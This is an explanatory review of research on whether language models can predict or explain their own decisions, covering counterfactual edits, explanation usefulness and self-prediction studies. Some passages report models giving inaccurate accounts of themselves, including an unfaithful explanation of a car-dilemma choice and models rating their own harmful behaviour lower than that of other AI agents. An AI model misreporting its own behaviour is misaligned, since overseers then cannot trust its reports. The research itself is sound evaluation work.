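This is weak evidence that understanding the system does harm. Of the suggestions people accepted, 22.6% were faulty in the better-informed group and 14.6% in the other, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.084). This analysis was exploratory and did not correct for multiple tests. Only 42% of the better-informed group were native English speakers, compared with 67% of the others, and after the researchers adjusted for this, the difference in faulty suggestions per word was no longer significant. The results of a pilot with eight people had pointed in the opposite direction.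 Apart from the errors, the two groups' letters were equally good. The experiment still gives some reason to doubt that explaining a system is enough to improve people's work with it.

It also shows that people don't always act on a visible signal. Most participants said they had noticed errors in the suggestions, and spelling mistakes are easy to fix, but some mistakes still ended up in the letters. People writing under time pressure may decide that checking isn't worth the time, or may focus on the content and miss the spelling.

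### How strong the case for a trustworthy signal is

Of the conditions in these studies, the one that seems to matter most for trial and error is a reliable signal of success, such as correct labels, a program's tests or a target picture. The reasoning for this is strong, because people can't tell a good revision from a bad one without such a signal. The experimental evidence is weaker. People without labels made almost no progress on tweets, and people who could see the target picture adapted well to a new image generator, but the tasks, models and participants all differed. None of these studies gave some people a score and withheld it from others while keeping everything else the same.

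In a fair test, each participant would label 100 messages before writing a prompt. Half the participants would then see how accurate each version of their prompt was on 50 of those messages, while the other half would see only the model's answers. Both groups' final scores would come from the other 50 messages. Participants would also need to relabel some messages at the end, since people may change their minds about what they want as they see more cases.

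*Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025) handles changing goals by expanding the test set as the prompt changes. Its simulated users reached a plateau within eight rounds, but their preferences were fixed, so the simulation didn't test how the method handles changing goals. Involving people in each change may have a different benefit. Users of *Promptimizer* (2025), a tool that lets them steer automatic revisions to a content filter, reported a stronger sense of why each change was made, though their reports don't show that they understood the reasons correctly.

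## Whether a model can say where its own boundary lies

Rerunning the sorter on every edit takes time. The employee at the shop-equipment company could instead ask it, "What would have to be different about this message for you to label it NOT URGENT?" The model would immediately reply with a rewritten message, which researchers call a self-generated counterfactual. If such replies were reliable, she could skip most of the searching.

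To check one, she has to send the rewritten message in a new conversation, because the model's earlier answer might otherwise influence the next. In tests of this kind, Dehghanighobadi et al. (2025) found that models' predictions often disagreed with the counterfactuals they had written, and *Mind the Gap* (2025) found on three classification tasks that the rewritten text did not always change the label. A rewrite that does change the label may still change much more of the text than necessary, and researchers can't measure the excess without knowing where the boundary is.

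### Tables small enough to run in full

This is why Mayne and colleagues used small tables. Besides predicting income from age and education, the models predicted whether a house would cost more than $1.5 million from its area, bedrooms, bathrooms and floors (1,600 combinations), and whether a patient had heart disease from age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol (1,936 combinations). The seven models included GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and OpenAI's reasoning model o3. A model's own answers define its boundary, so the predictions didn't have to be right about real houses or patients.

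After each prediction, they asked the model to revise the input so that it would have given the other answer. They measured the size of the revision by averaging the change in each of the p features, as a share of that feature's range:

d(x, x′) = (1/p) Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / rangeₖ

If x* is the nearest input that really does get the other answer, the excess distance of a suggestion x′ is

d(x, x′) − d(x, x*)

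Suppose the sorter uses only the hours since the fault began (0 to 100) and the number of people queuing (0 to 10), and it switches to NOT URGENT at 30 hours, however long the queue is. A customer reports a fault 10 hours old and a queue of four. The nearest message with the other label has a fault 30 hours old and the same queue, so its distance is ½ × (20/100 + 0/10) = 0.10.

When asked what would change its answer, the model suggests a fault 80 hours old and no queue. This edit changes the label, but its distance is ½ × (70/100 + 4/10) = 0.55, so the excess distance is 0.45. It also gives the employee the false impression that the queue matters. When asked for the smallest change, the model suggests a fault 20 hours old. The distance is only 0.05, but the edit is invalid because the label stays URGENT.

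### Too far or not far enough

The real models made both mistakes. The table gives averages over the seven models, with the excess distance as a percentage of the largest distance possible in the table.

| Task | Valid when asked freely | Excess distance | Valid when asked for the smallest edit | Excess distance of the valid edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 97% | 13% | 36% | 2% |
| House prices | 96% | 36% | 20% | 3% |
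| Heart disease | 98% | 36% | 27% | 2% |

When o3 was free to suggest any edit, its edits changed its answer every time, but they overshot by 16% on income, 42% on house prices and 50% on heart disease. When it had to edit a house so that the price would exceed $1.5 million, 46% of its suggestions were the largest house in the table, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. Anyone would expect that house to be expensive, so the suggestion reveals almost nothing about o3.

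The prompt for the smallest edit included instructions for calculating the distance and for making a revision that would fall "just the other side of your internal decision boundary". Most of the resulting edits did not cross the boundary. The low excess distances in the last column make the models look better at this task than they are, because they exclude every failed edit, and tiny edits succeed mainly when the original input is already close to the boundary.

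Across all models and tasks, the models suggested the smallest possible edit 2.9% of the time when asked for any edit and 14.9% of the time when asked for the smallest one. No model exceeded 32% on any task. More capable models were not consistently better. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had the highest validity on income, at 67%, but only 18% on house prices.

### Why the suggestions miss

If the models' answers were erratic, there would be no fixed boundary for them to describe. To test this, Mayne and colleagues had o3 write 50 versions of the income question and gave them to Llama-3.3-70B with random variation switched on. Llama's predictions were stable except in a narrow band, and 91.4% of the edits that had failed originally also failed under all 50 wordings. The check covers one model and the simplest task, and answers to ordinary text can depend more on wording. But it rules out an unstable boundary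 as the main reason for Llama's failures on this task.

Trouble with the distance formula doesn't explain the reasoning models' results either. When asked to pick the closest of four houses, o3 and two DeepSeek-R1 models were right 98% to 100% of the time. The other four models were right 58% to 72% of the time, so trouble with arithmetic may have contributed to their results.

Mayne and colleagues then read 30 of the larger DeepSeek model's reasoning traces about house prices. The model discussed what makes houses expensive and calculated distances correctly, but never considered what it would answer about the revised house. They gave the model a six-step plan that told it to predict its own answer to at least five candidates before choosing one. Validity rose only from 21.4% to 23.3%, and the valid edits became slightly larger. In one trace, the model worked out that removing 500 square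 feet from a 10,000-square-foot house was the smallest available change, then assumed this would bring the price below $1.5 million.

The researchers suspect that training is the cause, since it rewards models for knowing about the world but not for predicting how they would respond in a separate conversation. Karvonen and colleagues improved such predictions by training models on the results of edits.

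### Predicting the answer to an edited question

A model that can't write a good edit might still explain its answer well enough for someone else to predict what an edit would do. Hong and Roth tested this in January 2026 with yes/no questions that need some background knowledge, such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" They showed 28 university student volunteers a question, GPT-4's answer and an edited version of the question, and asked them to predict GPT-4's answer to the edited version. In the second half of the study, the volunteers also saw GPT-4's explanation of its original answer.

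The study used 50 questions with seven edits each. Three language models wrote follow-up questions freely, and the other four edits followed fixed recipes.

| Kind of edit | Example | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up by GPT-3.5 | | 56% | 54% |
| Follow-up by GPT-4 | | 46% | 47% |
| Follow-up by Llama-3.3 | | 58% | 58% |
| Changed premise | "If there were no king of France but a president instead…" | 36% | 40% |
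| Added facts | "Given that this animal is a large wild tiger…" | 76% | 82% |
| Related word | "car" becomes "sports car" | 76% | 80% |
| Stronger or weaker term | "all birds" becomes "some birds" | 82% | 84% |

Overall accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. Each percentage is based on at most 100 predictions, so chance could easily produce any of the differences between the last two columns, and probably the overall gain too. The explanations always came in the second half, so practice may also have helped. People's average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. An employee who reads the sorter's explanations may therefore feel much surer about its next answer without predicting it much better.

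Two language models did the same task on a larger set of questions and seemed to gain far more, about 31 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and 15 for GPT-4.1. But unlike the students, they could decline to guess, which Hong and Roth counted as a wrong answer. When GPT-4.1 predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-ups that GPT-4 had written, step-by-step explanations raised its score from 66% to 81%. Much of this gain came from guessing on more of the questions, 92% instead of 77%. When it did guess, its accuracy rose only from 86% to 88%. The judge models are also a poor substitute for people, since their yes/no predictions matched the students' only about 60% of the time.

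The students' written reasons suggest that an explanation helped when it stated a rule they could apply directly to the edited question, and hurt their predictions when it contained a plausible detail that had no bearing on the new answer. For example, GPT-4's explanation had compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, so one student inferred that it would call police work dangerous and changed a correct prediction to a wrong one.

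### How an explanation can help without locating the boundary

In one question, the students asked whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley. GPT-4 said no, because Oscars have a different purpose, shape and weight, and the game would damage them. In the edited question, somebody had altered the Oscars to match the size, shape and weight of standard pins. GPT-4's explanation lists several objections, but it doesn't show whether removing some of them would change the answer. It would be more helpful for a question about another actor's Oscars, because it gives no sign that the owner matters.

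The same goes for the sorter with the 30-hour boundary. If it explains that the fault is recent, the employee can guess that a shorter queue won't change the label. She will be right about every edit to the queue, and her average accuracy will rise, but she still won't know whether the label changes at 20 hours or at 40. Naming the smallest edit requires knowing where the label changes, so models can fail Mayne and colleagues' test even if their explanations help with most what-if questions.

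A larger study led by the same researcher supports this reading. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) collected explanations from 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on six prediction tasks and a set of dilemmas about self-driving cars. In the prediction tasks, the edited input was a record that differed from the original in one or two features. Five other language models predicted the explained model's answer with and without seeing its explanation.

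Explanations raised average accuracy for all 18 models, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. For GPT-5.2, it rose from 72.5% to 82.1%, which removed about a third of the errors:

(82.1 − 72.5) / (100 − 72.5) ≈ 35%

Much of the benefit came from learning which edits would not change the answer. When the answer stayed the same, the five predictors wrongly expected a change 17% to 39% of the time without an explanation and 12% to 20% of the time with one. If the answer stayed the same in about two-thirds of the pairs, this improvement would account for most or all of the gain. In Hong and Roth's study, the judges tended to repeat the model's first answer, and explanations generally weakened that tendency too.

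Some explanations misled the predictors. For the models examined, all five predictors were wrong after seeing between 6% and 15% of the explanations. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car with failed brakes continue and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women. It explained that when the numbers were equal, it preferred not to intervene. But when the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, so a reader who trusted the explanation would have predicted the wrong answer.

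Mayne, Kang and colleagues also replaced some of the models' explanations with those of models that had given the same answer but came from other families. The model's own explanation was slightly more useful in every family tested. They take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves, but the advantage is about one percentage point of accuracy or less.

### Tests on models released in 2026

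Nobody seems to have repeated the full-table test on a model released in 2026, so the newest models may place their edits better than o3 did. The closest recent evidence is in *Strangers to Themselves*, where Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested 12 model configurations, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They asked each model to predict how often it would behave in a certain way under different conditions, such as how often it would abandon a correct answer when a user objected, for each of many exam subjects. They compared the predictions with measured rates, using a correlation that is 1 when the two rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated.

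| What the prediction was based on | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's view of itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's view of itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's view of "capable AI agents in general", after seeing the questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' views of themselves, after seeing the questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

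Asking a model about itself worked no better than asking it about AI in general. The large 2026 models did not do detectably better than the smaller ones, though the comparison was too imprecise to rule out a modest improvement. When given only a description, models also estimated their own rates of harmful behaviour to be about 15 percentage points lower than those of a typical AI agent.

This test is about rates over whole groups of questions, and a model could estimate those badly but still explain a particular answer well. That may be why Mayne, Kang and colleagues found a small advantage for a model's own explanations while Blandfort and Pawar found no clear advantage for self-knowledge. Still, the newer study gives no reason to expect that a model's account of its boundary is now accurate enough to replace an experiment.

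### Using the answer as a first guess

A suggestion that is too large can still save work, because it gives the employee two messages with different labels to search between. In the example with the 30-hour boundary, she would first check that the suggested message (80 hours, no queue) changes the label. Putting the four people back in the queue leaves the label at NOT URGENT, so the change to the queue wasn't needed. She can then repeatedly halve the gap between 10 and 80 hours. Tests at 45, 27.5, 36 and 32 hours place the switch between 27.5 and 32. With a real model she would run each version enough times to measure its outcome rate, and with free text she might have no scale to halve. The search also finds the boundary only along one line, so a smaller edit might exist elsewhere.

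Explanations are better suited to deciding what to test. If the sorter's explanation for labelling a message urgent is that the fault was recent, the employee has a hypothesis about the date and some reason to test it before the queue. She still needs to run the test because, judging by the students' results, the explanation alone will probably raise her confidence more than her accuracy.

Advice to customers or patients needs stricter checking. In an example from Mayne and colleagues, a doctor asks what would have made a model rate a patient's risk of heart disease as low, and is told that a blood pressure of 110 would have been enough. If the suggested change is too small, the patient could reach 110 and still get the same rating, and if it is too large, 120 might have been enough. Running the model again at each figure would take seconds, but it would only show what the model predicts,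 not the patient's actual risk.
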